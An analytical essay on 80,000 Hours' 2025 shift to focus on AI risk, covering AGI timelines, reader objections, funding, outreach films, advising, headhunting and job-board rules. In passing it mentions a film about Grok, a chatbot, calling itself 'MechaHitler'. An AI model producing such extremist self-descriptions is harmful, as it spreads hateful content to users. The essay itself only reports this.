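The later forecast, which is consistent with the 2026 footnote, lowers the value of the AI article by about a sixth but still leaves it well ahead. Even if AGI had no chance of arriving by 2030, the AI article would still have the higher value as long as the chance of AGI between 2030 and 2035 was above 25%.

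The result depends most on the 2 in the third row. Someone who thinks AI safety is the best problem to work on even if AGI is decades away would put a 4 or a 5 there, so no forecast could make the other article the better choice. Someone who doubts the 2016 ranking would keep the number low, and would choose the AI article only if they expected AGI fairly soon. The date of AGI therefore matters most to people the ranking never convinced, including many of the readers who objected in 2025.

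An extreme sceptic could still reject the conclusion. In a discussion titled *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one contributor put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. If that were right, the new focus would be very hard to defend, but the estimate is difficult to reconcile with the progress that Wiblin describes. By mid-2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and the length of task they could manage was doubling every four months. The same sceptic is more convincing in complaining that well-known forecasts rest on their authors' guesses. *AI 2027*, a scenario that 80,000 Hours promoted in a video, had left out the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find. Wiblin reports that including it made the scenario's dates one to two years later.

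In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one contributor argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify everything that effective altruists now spend on AI. Another replied that the money might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament, and that some policies proposed for AI safety, such as racing China, could make a catastrophe more likely. No forecast can settle that disagreement, because an early date makes it more urgent both to do good work on AI and to avoid harmful work.

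How people should help also depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it is three years away, 80,000 Hours should look for experienced people who can start now, and a student who begins a doctorate may finish too late. If it is 15 years away, the older advice about building career capital applies again. Wiblin points out that even prominent sceptics, who used to think human-level AI was many decades off, now tend to say about ten years. He does not think that is a comfortable amount of time to prepare either.

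### Objections and replies

The announcement drew a long discussion on the EA Forum. Many readers approved, and some had worried that EA organisations would react too slowly to AI. One critic worked on AI full-time and mostly accepted longtermism, but thought there was too much uncertainty for a central EA organisation to commit to one cause.

Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at something impressive but not transformative. The head of the website programme admitted this was a worry. She said the staff would tell readers how uncertain they were, and that people who plan around an early date are making a bet that might fail. She added that slow AI progress would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world. Another reader thought the question overlooked the credibility 80,000 Hours would gain if it had correctly identified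 the most important problem ever. AI did not level off in the following year and a half, so 80,000 Hours has not lost credibility for that reason. It could still lose some trust if AGI takes until 2040, particularly among people who remember the original wording.

Several readers were more upset by how 80,000 Hours made the change than by the change itself. A newcomer to the movement complained that there had been no public consultation and no warning, and said a few months' notice would have let other careers services prepare. Nick Laing, another reader, found the announcement tone-deaf because it barely mentioned the most serious downsides. Bowerman apologised for the hurt it had caused. Other staff wished they had shown more of their thinking about the downsides, and said publishing the strategy at least let other organisations adjust.

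This answers the complaint about tone better than the one about consultation. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, said 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. She meant this as reassurance that nobody had rushed, but it also suggests there was time to warn people. 80,000 Hours was entitled to decide without asking anyone, and a consultation might well have changed nothing. But giving notice would have taken little effort and would have helped Probably Good, a smaller careers service that covers many causes and was the obvious place to send people.

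A bigger objection was that EA would lose its best-known way of attracting newcomers. People often join the movement through global health or animal welfare and only later take an interest in AI. An organiser at the University of Chicago said his group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. A French reader who had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good with his career was quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI. He went on to give more to AI than to any other cause and managed the French translation of the career guide.

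The staff mostly accepted that this was a loss. Messinger called it "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking. Bowerman said that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. His colleagues hoped that a more urgent message would attract older people, who had found the previous one less appealing. They also argued that the old website misled visitors by seeming open to many causes when the staff thought one was far more pressing than the rest.

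The point about honesty is a good reason to tell readers that AI comes first, but it doesn't require the staff to stop writing about other things. The French reader's story is awkward for the staff because, even on AI, a broad website found a donor and volunteer whom a narrow one would have missed. One story can't show how common such cases are, and the staff would have to weigh them against the people who came because of the new message and would have ignored the old one.

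Some critics wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under another name. One wrote that no new project could quickly replace 13 years of refinement, a high search ranking and the community's trust. The staff had considered a second website but leaned against it because it would take a lot of work and need years to build an audience, and because they wanted their existing audience to hear what they really believed.

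The reputation that made 80,000 Hours useful as a general adviser would also make it useful as an adviser on AI, and each side thought the other job would be easier for someone new to take on. The forecast matters more here than anywhere else in the dispute, because spending two or three years building a new name would be a terrible plan with five years left but much more reasonable with 10 or 15. The revision of early 2026 therefore weakened this reply more than it weakened the general case for working on AI, although Wiblin's summer forecast restored some of the reply's strength. The staff left open the possibility of a separate site at some point.

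Geoffrey Miller objected from the opposite direction. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well and thought that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop it. The staff were less pessimistic about AGI than Miller, but thought it would be harder than he did to persuade the whole world to give up such a profitable technology. They agreed that working out how a pause might function was within the new focus. Wiblin has since moved some way towards Miller's view. He declined to sign a well-known open letter for a pause in 2023, but in July 2026 he said that the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the downsides. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published that November, Wiblin (2026) urged ordinary people to pressure their governments, and argued that the United States could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty if it made this its top priority.

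One reader asked 80,000 Hours to state in advance what would make it return to a broader focus, such as investment in AI falling below a certain sum or models failing a certain test by 2030. The announcement had already said that the staff would need strong reasons to change direction again, and that they planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Neither the revised announcement nor the May 2026 strategy lists such signs. The strategy says only that 80,000 Hours would change its priorities if it no longer thought that advanced AI was the most pressing problem, and outsiders can't check whether the staff are keeping to that principle.

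The number of people working on AI risk might be a better condition for reconsidering the focus than a date alone, since the case for the focus could still hold if advanced AI arrived several years later than expected. The strategy calls AI risk neglected because only a few thousand people work on it. 80,000 Hours could say how many more would have to join before the next recruit did more good in another field. It could also agree to reconsider if the narrower service placed no more people in useful jobs than the broad one had.

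### Whether the funder drove the change

80,000 Hours gave no financial reason for its decision, but its funding makes it fair to ask whether money played a part. Open Philanthropy was paying for most of its work, and since October 2023 had labelled the grants as spending on global catastrophic risks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, Open Philanthropy made its latest marketing grant to 80,000 Hours in February 2025, a month before the announcement.

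80,000 Hours ranked AI as its top problem in 2016 and received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. This order counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy simply told 80,000 Hours to focus on AI, and is good evidence that the staff did not adopt the ranking to please an existing funder. It is weaker evidence that they came up with the ranking on their own, because they used a method of comparing problems that Open Philanthropy had devised.

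The staff were also slow to follow the new label, if they followed it at all. In 2024, the first full year after the change, more than two thirds of the podcast's main episodes were not about AI. One critic of the announcement found it confusing because 80,000 Hours had recently given factory farming and war between great powers more prominent places on its list of problems. The record of the February 2025 grant describes the recipient as a source of advice on careers in what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and mentions no condition about AI.

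Bowerman's appointment in January 2024 may also explain the timing. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours says the appointment gave it enough stability to develop the new focus. If the staff had been discussing the change for more than a year by March 2025, the discussion began around the time he started. But that was also only a few months after the new grant label, so the dates are consistent with either explanation.

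A funder can influence an organisation without asking for anything. Suppose the staff of 80,000 Hours had decided in 2024 to give global health as much attention as AI. Open Philanthropy also cared about global health, but the team there that funded 80,000 Hours existed to reduce catastrophic risks, and no other donor gave nearly as much. The staff would probably have had to find a new main funder or shrink. They may never have wanted such a plan, but they wouldn't have needed a funder to tell them that it would put most of their income at risk, while a narrower strategy would not.

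Apart from the funding, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours drew on the same movement, read the same forecasts, and had people who moved from one to the other or sat on the same boards. Two such groups would often reach the same conclusion at about the same time even if neither influenced the other. Open Philanthropy may equally have kept funding 80,000 Hours because the two already agreed.

Most likely, the staff narrowed their focus because they believed their own argument, and their funding made this choice much easier than the alternative. Better evidence probably exists. Bowerman's post was a shortened version of an internal strategy document that 80,000 Hours has not published in full, and the boards and the funder presumably discussed the plan in writing. If those papers showed that the staff had costed a broader strategy and rejected it for lack of a donor, the funder's role would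 look much larger.

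## How readers are reached, advised and matched with employers

Millions of people a year come across 80,000 Hours, and a little over a thousand get a call with one of its advisers. Its headhunters know of a few dozen people they have helped into jobs since 2023. AI software now does part of the work at nearly every stage between reaching readers and placing them in jobs.

Suppose Helen, who is 36 and manages software engineers at an insurance company, has never heard of effective altruism. YouTube recommends her a film about superintelligence, and a year later she applies for a job at a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

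### Films, podcasts, the website and the book

The film comes from AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025. The film retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Staff expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the film had 8.9 million, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Chana Messinger, 2025), and by March 2026 it had passed 10 million. A second film told how Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, came to call itself "MechaHitler".

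Messinger, who runs the video team, thinks an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. The last two rows of the table apply those rates to her costs. Viewers are less likely than readers of the website to be the sort of people 80,000 Hours is looking for, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the website.

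| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |
| Cost of matching an hour of reading, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.20 |
| Cost of matching an hour of reading, at 1/300 | $33 | $120 |

Messinger thought that even the lowest rate compared well with other services that 80,000 Hours considers worth running. The films look worse against a rough benchmark from a reader on the EA Forum, who divided the organisation's total costs by the hours people spent on its content and got $18 an hour for 2024, up from about $15 in 2022. At the lowest rate, the first film would cost nearly twice the 2024 figure and the second more than six times. The $18 is too high for content alone, because the costs include advising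 and headhunting and the hours do not.

The range is so wide because the team knows little about who watches the films or what they do afterwards. When a reader asked what the films were for, Messinger said the team had not yet settled on a measure of success, so it did not know how much impact it was having. It also had not decided what to ask viewers to do. Some viewers called the first film speculative or alarmist, and Matt Reardon, who joined 80,000 Hours as an adviser in 2021, objected that it didn't make an argument. The third film, announced on the EA Forum in March 2026, was meant to fix that by going through the whole case for worrying about AI.

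The first film also makes the organisation's totals harder to interpret. People spent more than twice as long watching it as they had spent on everything 80,000 Hours published in 2024, so any total that includes it mostly measures that film's audience.

The older services grew more steadily, according to 80,000 Hours:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 4.59 million | 6.00 million | 6.61 million |
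| Hours on the website | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 |
| Hours of podcast listening and viewing | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |

The average visit to the website in 2024 lasted under a minute and a half, so most visitors can't have read much. People spend much longer on the podcast, and its audience listened for a combined 43 years in 2024. Much of the podcast's recent growth came from filming the interviews, and YouTube's share of audience time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. The staff suspect that YouTube viewers are less engaged than listeners on other platforms.

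Helen may also get the advice without visiting 80,000 Hours, by asking a chatbot how to work on AI safety. If the chatbot draws on an 80,000 Hours article, she will not appear in any of these figures. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours counts the chatbots its readers use as part of its target audience.

Readers may also come across the organisation's book in a shop. Penguin Random House published *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* in late May 2026, after Benjamin Todd had spent most of a year revising it. The self-published 2017 edition reached about 60,000 readers, and 80,000 Hours reported that Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years. The publisher calls it an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller, which is a good start but doesn't show how well it will sell over two years.

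Two of the three new chapters are about AI. In *I'm publishing a book*, Todd explains that one covers the skills that will become most valuable as AI advances and the other covers the most pressing AI risks. The third is about how to make career decisions. 80,000 Hours describes the book as "cause-agnostic", meaning it doesn't assume the reader has chosen a problem to work on. Its structure fits that description, but 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) says the new chapters explain why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

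The book therefore preserves some of the broad entry point that critics of the 2025 change feared losing. A reader who cares about malaria can use most of the book, but will find personal advice from 80,000 Hours harder to get than Helen will.

### Paying for an audience

YouTube's software showed Helen the film for free, but many other people first heard of 80,000 Hours through paid promotion. The organisation hired its first full-time outreach worker in January 2022, and reported that by May its newsletter was on course to gain subscribers at four times the previous year's rate. Staff aimed most of the advertisements at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities. They also paid YouTube channels to mention the organisation. 80,000 Hours found that these sponsorships were its biggest source of growth, with one bringing in about 18,000 subscribers. New subscribers could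 choose a free book, and staff gave away more than 120,000 copies from 2022 to 2024.

Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. If it spent the money evenly over that period, about $3.8 million was spent in 2023 and 2024, when the newsletter gained roughly 283,000 subscribers. That is about $14 per subscriber, assuming paid marketing brought in all of them.

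Whether $14 per subscriber is a good price depends on what subscribers do next. To use two invented rates, if one in 1,000 moves into a much more useful career as a result, each move costs $14,000, which would be a bargain, but if one in 20,000 does, each costs $280,000. The marketing had met or exceeded the staff's expectations on average, but an analysis from the second quarter of 2025 changed their minds about its cost. They have not published the analysis, so outsiders can't check how it defined a promising user or how far the advertisements fell short.

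80,000 Hours cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, but kept offering free books and moved staff towards helping the podcast and website grow without advertising. In the second half of 2025, the newsletter grew more slowly and visits to the website fell, which 80,000 Hours attributed mainly to the cuts.

Paid marketing has probably grown again since then. In a job advertisement from May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026), the marketing team gives its yearly budget as around $2 million and says it is "aiming to scale quickly over the next few years". The team also mentions sponsorships with Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, two very popular YouTube science channels, although such sponsorships were one of the two things it had cut back because of the 2025 analysis.

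The size of the rebound is less certain. The same advertisement gives $2 million as the yearly average since 2022, so the figure may partly reflect past spending, and the book launch may have raised spending for a few months. 80,000 Hours has not publicly explained why it wants to expand again. Its advertising may now reach the right people more effectively, or staff may be willing to pay more to reach them. The new marketer is supposed to check whether the results reported by advertising platforms match what people go on to do, which is the right check to make before spending more.

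### Advice from software and from people

Readers who wonder whether their experience is useful can ask the AI advisor straight away. 80,000 Hours launched a test version in late 2025 under the name AdvisorBot. Users make an account, upload a CV and type their questions, and the chatbot suggests vacancies from the job board. It can also help them prepare for a call with a human adviser. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* warns that the chatbot is experimental, that it doesn't necessarily represent the staff's views, and that administrators may review the conversations.

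80,000 Hours has changed its advice on whether to try its chatbot or a human adviser first. In the summer of 2026, its *Personalised career advice* told newcomers to start with the chatbot and to apply for a human adviser when they wanted to go further. By late November, its *Talk through what's happening in AI* put the call with a human first and offered the chatbot mainly to people who doubted they would qualify for a call or wanted help at once.

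Most people who apply for a call don't get one.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column is only a rough guide to the chance of acceptance, because some people have more than one call and advisers now also approach promising people who never applied. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) reported that advisers spoke to about half of the applicants in 2021. But these details are far too small to explain the trend. Applications grew tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold. By mid-2025 the staff had also raised their standard for accepting people, which reduced the number of calls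 by about 20%.

The application takes about ten minutes. Applicants answer two substantive questions, about which problems they think are most pressing and which careers they are considering. Helen writes that she is worried about AI, which helps her application. In a 2025 discussion, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of advising said that his team would apply "a higher bar" to people who were not mainly interested in working on AI, but would still talk to people about the other problems on its list, including animal welfare. Another contributor advised organisers to send only people who were leaning towards AI or might suit it, and to warn them that they would hear only about AI careers. This went further than the head of advising had, but an organiser whose students were interested in global health could reasonably decide that applying would be a waste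 of time for most of them.

Software reads applications first. Staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When they are highly confident that the system's decision matches the one a staff member would have made, it can take effect without anyone reading the application. Staff check the system periodically, and applicants can ask for another review. One person would need nearly five months to read the 2024 applications at five minutes each.

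Such a system can go wrong when the policy changes. The old decisions date mostly from years when the advisers were happy to talk to bright undergraduates with no settled plans. The advisers now focus on people who can make a big difference soon, which 80,000 Hours says often means at least five years of work experience. If nobody adjusted the criteria, the software would keep selecting the people the advisers used to want. The staff may well have adjusted them, but they don't report an error rate or the share of applicants assessed only by the software.

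The preference for experience, which benefits Helen, follows from the belief that AGI may arrive soon. Employers who work on AI risk often tell the advisers that experienced people are the hardest to hire, especially in policy, law, operations and management. A student can still apply, but is more likely to end up using the chatbot.

Helen gets an answer within two or three weeks and picks an adviser. On the video call, the adviser tells her which jobs are hard to fill and where someone with her background is most needed, and tests her reasons for wanting to leave insurance. If the adviser thinks she can do more good by staying where she is, the adviser will say so. Otherwise, the most valuable part of the call may be an introduction to a hiring manager, funder or possible collaborator. The advisers made over 1,500 of these introductions in a year, more than one per call. They sometimes stay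 in touch afterwards.

The description of the call has changed along with the strategy. An earlier version began with help in evaluating causes and career options, while the newer one begins with an overview of the organisations working on AI risk. People who don't know what problem to work on are still welcome to apply, but the service has moved from helping people choose a problem towards finding a place for those who have already chosen AI.

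In 2024, people who had the calls gave them an average rating of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. Over the life of the service, 95% have said they would recommend it to a friend, and 76% have reported changing their plans to something with more impact. All three measures rest on people's own judgement, so a persuasive adviser would score well even if the advice was wrong. People who reported changing their plans also may not have changed jobs.

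### More staff

In 2025 the team said staffing was the main limit on advising's growth. Each adviser holds 10 to 12 calls a week, and only four were taking calls at the end of 2025. So 80,000 Hours is automating what it can and hiring for the rest.

80,000 Hours had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff and contractors in 2020, 24 in 2022 and 37 in 2024. In early 2026 it reached 50 staff, not counting contractors. Twelve worked in career services, 15 in operations, three in the chief executive's office, and 20 on the podcast, videos, website and marketing. Operations is the largest single team partly because the organisation now has to do its own finance and personnel work, much of which Effective Ventures used to do.

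When Koehler (2026) advertised eight more positions on the EA Forum, one reader called it "crazy" that such a central organisation had only 50 staff after 15 years. The reply was that 80,000 Hours had believed in hiring slowly and setting a high bar, probably too strongly, and that not growing earlier was likely a mistake. The changes of chief executive had also made recruiting hard.

### How the headhunters make a list

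Some months after her call, Helen might hear from an employer she has never contacted. The headhunters keep a database of more than 16,000 people and send names to organisations that are trying to make advanced AI go well. In 2025, 80,000 Hours said the service only found candidates, leaving employers to pitch the jobs and assess the candidates themselves.

80,000 Hours first offered headhunting from 2018 to January 2021. It stopped because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money, and because it thought it was running too many programmes for a small team. It later restarted the service because by 2023 the staff were familiar with far more people's careers, and there were many more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security. They had also come to expect transformative AI sooner, which favours a service that can fill a vacancy within months.

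At first, each search took two to five hours of staff time. In late April 2025, the team launched an automated version. A hiring manager filled in a form, a large language model produced a list, and a person checked it and sent it within two working days. Each search now took about five minutes of human attention. The team completed 100 searches that quarter, up from a previous record of 47.

The staff did not know how the automated lists compared with the ones people made, and called this "a big uncertainty". By March 2026 they were focusing their development work on searches that a person carries out with AI's help. They had decided that a few excellent searches for the most important organisations were worth more than many good ones, and hoped that the lessons would also improve the automatic tool. They did not say that the automated lists had been poor. But in mid-2025 they had found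 that they could easily produce 10 to 20 lists a week and were mainly short of important jobs to search for, so saving more time on each list was of little use.

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist* (2026), a job advertisement, describes how a search now works:

1. The headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's comments on a first list.
2. With the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the headhunter writes a rubric, which is a set of criteria for judging how well somebody fits the job.
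3. The software searches the database, and the headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 people.
4. The headhunter cuts these down to the ones worth sending and adds anyone else who seems suitable.

Helen's ranking depends largely on the rubric. She will rank far below the top 300 if it favors research experience in AI safety, but she may be one of the first names the headhunter sees if it favors people who have managed engineers in a heavily regulated industry.

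The newer method seems to produce lists that employers use more. In the second quarter of 2026 the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted its candidates more than 2,000 times. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026) reports that this was 51% more searches and 2.7 times as many contacts as in the first quarter. Contacts per search therefore rose from about six to about eleven. By August the team again had too little staff time to handle all the requests it received.

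The team estimates that its lists still include only one in six of the people employers eventually hire. Roughly half of the people hired were never in the database, and about a third were in it but were not picked out by the search. The headhunters therefore find about one in three of the eventual hires who are in the database. For the most important searches, nearly two thirds of the people hired were missing from the database.

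This is why 80,000 Hours wanted to hire somebody to run the database. The job includes arranging to share data with fellowships and training programmes, and finding ways for the advisers, job board and AI products to collect information that the headhunters can pass on. A CV leaves out much of what makes somebody right for a job, such as how well they did their work and what offers they would consider. As the database holds more of this information, its users need to know more about where it goes. According to the advertisement, the new lead should make sure that staff can say where each piece of information came from and what permission they have to use it.

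### What counts as a placement

From the restart in 2023 until it wrote its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements (about one for every 20 searches) in which the search had "some search-counterfactual effect".

"Counterfactual" here mostly refers to how the employer found the person. 80,000 Hours says that in each of the 15 placements it had counted so far in 2025, the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. Helen would count if the nonprofit hired her after first hearing of her from a list, but not if she had already applied after seeing the vacancy on the job board.

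This test is sensible and stricter than counting everybody on a list who gets the job. But it is far from a full measure of counterfactual impact, because it leaves out the runner-up and whatever Helen would have done instead. If she would have found an equally useful job six months later, the search added six months of her work. 80,000 Hours also says that in the 15 cases somebody took a job "that otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", which is a much stronger claim.

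The true success rate is probably higher than one in 20. The team ran 227 searches in 2023 and 2024 combined, at most 47 in the first quarter of 2025 and 100 in the second. So at least 117 of the 491 searches took place after June 2025, shortly before the review came out, and few of those employers would have finished hiring by then. Other employers may have hired somebody from a list without telling 80,000 Hours.

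The searches also took little time. Even if each of the 491 had taken two to five hours, as searches used to, each known placement would have required between 40 and 100 hours of searching, or roughly one to two and a half working weeks. Building the database and talking to employers took more time. This work is a good use of a headhunter's time if the average person placed is even slightly better for a few years than whoever would have had the job otherwise.

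In August 2026, while advertising for more headhunters, De Santis (2026) wrote that the service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. She did not say whether all of them would pass the test that 80,000 Hours applied to the earlier 15, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The one-in-six estimate can't be used to count placements either. Applying it to the 187 searches in a single quarter would give about 31 hires, nearly as many as the team knows of in more than a year and a half. Some of those searches will end without a hire, and the team will learn the results of others late. Some of the people hired would have applied anyway, as Helen might have if she had seen the vacancy first.

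## How the job board selects and presents jobs

Helen could have used the job board without anyone's approval, whereas she needed an adviser to accept her application and a headhunter to pick out her name. The board shows a short summary of each vacancy, which staff produce with help from a language model, and links to the employer's advertisement.

The board's main purpose is to help readers turn career advice into a specific move, but it also introduces people to the rest of the website. According to *Open position*, an older 80,000 Hours advertisement for someone to run the board, only the homepage brought in more visitors at the time, and users spent about 670 hours a month on the board, more than on any other page.

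It has grown a great deal since 2020, as figures from 80,000 Hours show:

| | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

In four years, the number of vacancies tripled and clicks rose more than sixfold, while visits to the whole website nearly doubled. A click only means that somebody opened the employer's page, so the figures show growing interest but not necessarily more applications. In the two years to mid-2025, the team more than halved the main staff time that the board takes, partly by automating the work.

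### How a vacancy gets on the board

Staff keep a list of organisations and regularly check their vacancy pages. They also hear about jobs from colleagues, outside experts and people who send in suggestions. In 2019 they looked at about 20,000 listings and published 1,000.

A job can qualify for the board by letting someone help solve one of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or by building career capital for working on those problems later. Many jobs do both.

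80,000 Hours says its staff usually spend less than a minute on a job's details if they already know the organisation and the type of job. They take longer over unfamiliar ones, and sometimes ask an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field. In under a minute, staff can notice that a job is in the wrong department but can't work out how much good it would do, so they must make most of that judgement earlier, when they form a view of the employer and that kind of work.

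80,000 Hours says that it endorses the jobs on its board, not the organisations offering them, because a large company or government department can do harm overall and still have useful posts. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds, and opinions of an organisation also affect what the board lists. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, removed all the opportunities at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it. Barnes mentioned the removal only later, in a discussion of whether other groups would still work with Manifund.

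In *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes says he would not post a job he thought harmful overall in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than somebody else, which he considers "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He might post a job in which an average person would do harm but a typical user of the board would do good, though he could not think of an example.

80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing as a good sign but to infer nothing from a job's absence. The staff know that they miss jobs at new organisations, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and jobs advertised in languages other than English. Very large employers also have too many vacancies for anyone to sift. Many jobs are never advertised. Barnes estimates that this is true of more than 80% of senior hires in the EA movement, so the board is least complete for experienced people, who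 have the most to gain from the headhunters.

### Ranking and highlights

Users can sort the vacancies by date or closing date, or by one of two formulas that combine the staff's rating of a job with its age. The team adapted the formulas from one that Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, used to rank its links:

$$\text{score} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{(\text{working days since publication})^{k}}$$

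The exponent $k$ is 1.8 in the "Recent Ranked" order and 1.1 in the "Ranked" order. A higher exponent makes a job sink faster as it ages. Suppose the staff gave one job a rating of 9 and published it ten working days ago, and gave another a rating of 3 and published it five working days ago. (The ratings are invented.)

| | Recent Ranked | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Better job, ten days old | 158 | 794 |
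| Weaker job, five days old | 221 | 681 |

The weaker job comes second under "Ranked" and first in the other order, so "Ranked" suits users who want the best jobs and don't mind a few old ones.

In late 2025 the team tested other ways of ranking jobs. 80,000 Hours reported that the existing ranking did best, but did not say by what measure. If the measure was clicks, the winning order is the one people find most attractive, which may not be the one that leads to the most good. The team missed its target for clicks that quarter because it had put its effort into a personal portal, where users can get recommended jobs and track their applications.

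Since 2025 the staff have also tagged the jobs they think matter most as "highlighted", and users can hide all the others. The tag is probably more useful to a hurried reader than either formula, because it directly shows which jobs the staff would look at first.

### Two steps towards AI

The highlights were part of the board's first move towards AI, which came with the new strategy of March 2025. Barnes raised the standard for other jobs mainly by changing how the staff spent their time. They had been looking for new organisations and weighing up borderline jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but much of that time now went to AI safety. For the other fields they relied more on outsiders such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start them. 80,000 Hours accepted that it might miss less established groups as a result,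 though a well-known malaria charity, for example, could still expect to see its vacancies on the board. It also redesigned its page of recommended organisations, which had featured the best ones in each field, to concentrate on AI, with some biosecurity.

In a second, firmer cut in July 2026, Barnes stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Junior jobs in these fields remain, so a recent graduate can still find a first job at a malaria charity. The board defines "junior" as one to four years of experience, "mid" as five to nine and "senior" as ten or more.

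Barnes gave his reasons in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*. Several models released in the preceding months, including Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, had improved faster than he expected. He now thought it quite likely that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, and plausible that it would arrive within five years. With so little time, he doubted that the transition would go well by default. Other work would become relatively more important if progress levelled off, but he thought that very unlikely. He described the situation as "all-hands-on-deck" and concluded that experienced people would do significantly more good in jobs connected with transformative AI.

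These are the arguments for the 2025 strategy, made with more confidence, and they have the same weak points. They add the judgement that no senior job in global health is good enough to list, which is a stronger claim than that the average AI job is more valuable than the average job in global health. Some AI jobs are mediocre, and a few people who run large health programmes affect millions of lives. Barnes must think either that the gap between the fields is wider than the gap between good and bad jobs within them, or that a simple rule is worth the occasional mistake.

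#### The exceptions

The change did not affect biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism, or macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about humanity's future. Barnes expects powerful AI to help people make biological weapons and to unsettle the balance between nuclear powers. Biosecurity also seems valuable to him whatever happens with AI. He wants people to keep asking where they can do the most good, even if they conclude that 80,000 Hours is wrong.

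The board kept junior jobs in the three reduced fields because Barnes hopes that people who take them will later move to AI. Many charities in the EA movement teach their staff to put numbers on their uncertainty and to think in expected values, and he considers these habits very useful for work on AI. He admits that the charities don't advertise the jobs to move people into AI.

That is awkward for the charities, because an employer that spends two years training a graduate would normally like to keep her. Barnes argues that the charities are still better off than if he listed nothing, which is true as long as some of the people they hire stay, or do enough good before they leave. But the charities now get help filling the posts where a good person is easiest to find, and no help with the senior ones.

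The number of jobs the rule removed is unclear. Barnes says that the number of jobs outside AI did not fall dramatically, and he planned to accept slightly more early-career jobs to make up for part of the loss. His count of the board's biosecurity listings for 2025 gives a rough comparison. Of 287 jobs, 113 were only for people with less than five years of experience, 133 were only for people with more, and 41 spanned both ranges. If jobs in global health divided in the same way, the rule would have removed nearly half of them. Since Barnes saw no dramatic drop, the board had probably already been listing fewer senior jobs in these fields.

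The tags also only loosely indicate who gets hired. Barnes had cited the biosecurity count to dispute a claim that the field often selects for very experienced people, though he agreed that it had few openings for junior people. One job seeker replied that many "junior" posts were also open to senior candidates, or asked for a doctorate. When the applicants are strong, an entry-level job can go to someone in mid-career.

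#### The objections

One of the five objections Barnes answered in his announcement was that problems outside AI remain much more solvable. He agreed, but thought the difference was too small to outweigh AI's urgency and importance. He gave no numbers, so the reader has to take this largely on trust.

Another objection was that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI because of their personal fit. Barnes replied that fit usually depends on the type of job rather than the field, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This is a good answer for an accountant, who could leave a malaria charity for an AI institute and lose very little, but a bad one for a parasitologist with 15 years of experience or a vet who has spent her career on farmed fish welfare. People's skills tend to become more specific to their field the longer they work in it, and the rule applies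 to jobs for people with long experience. 80,000 Hours' own formula multiplies all the other factors in a job by personal fit.

Barnes's better reply is that any standard for listing jobs will exclude some people's best option. He sees this as a real drawback, but thinks it is worth accepting in order to state clearly what the staff believe.

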